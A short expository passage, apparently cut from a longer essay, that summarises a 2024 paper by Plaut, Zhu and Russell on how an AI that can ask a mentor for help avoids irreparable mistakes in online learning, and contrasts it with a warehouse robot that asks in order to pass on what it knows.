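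The situation is different when the human knows more than the AI. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an AI that can consult a mentor and may make irreparable mistakes. It proves that, in general, the AI must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the AI could learn in a setting without catastrophes, one algorithm makes both the rate of questions and the shortfall in performance approach zero over time. That AI can stop asking once it has learned what its mentor would do, whereas the warehouse robot asks in order to pass on what it knows and may have to ask again every time someone sends it to the damaged shelf.
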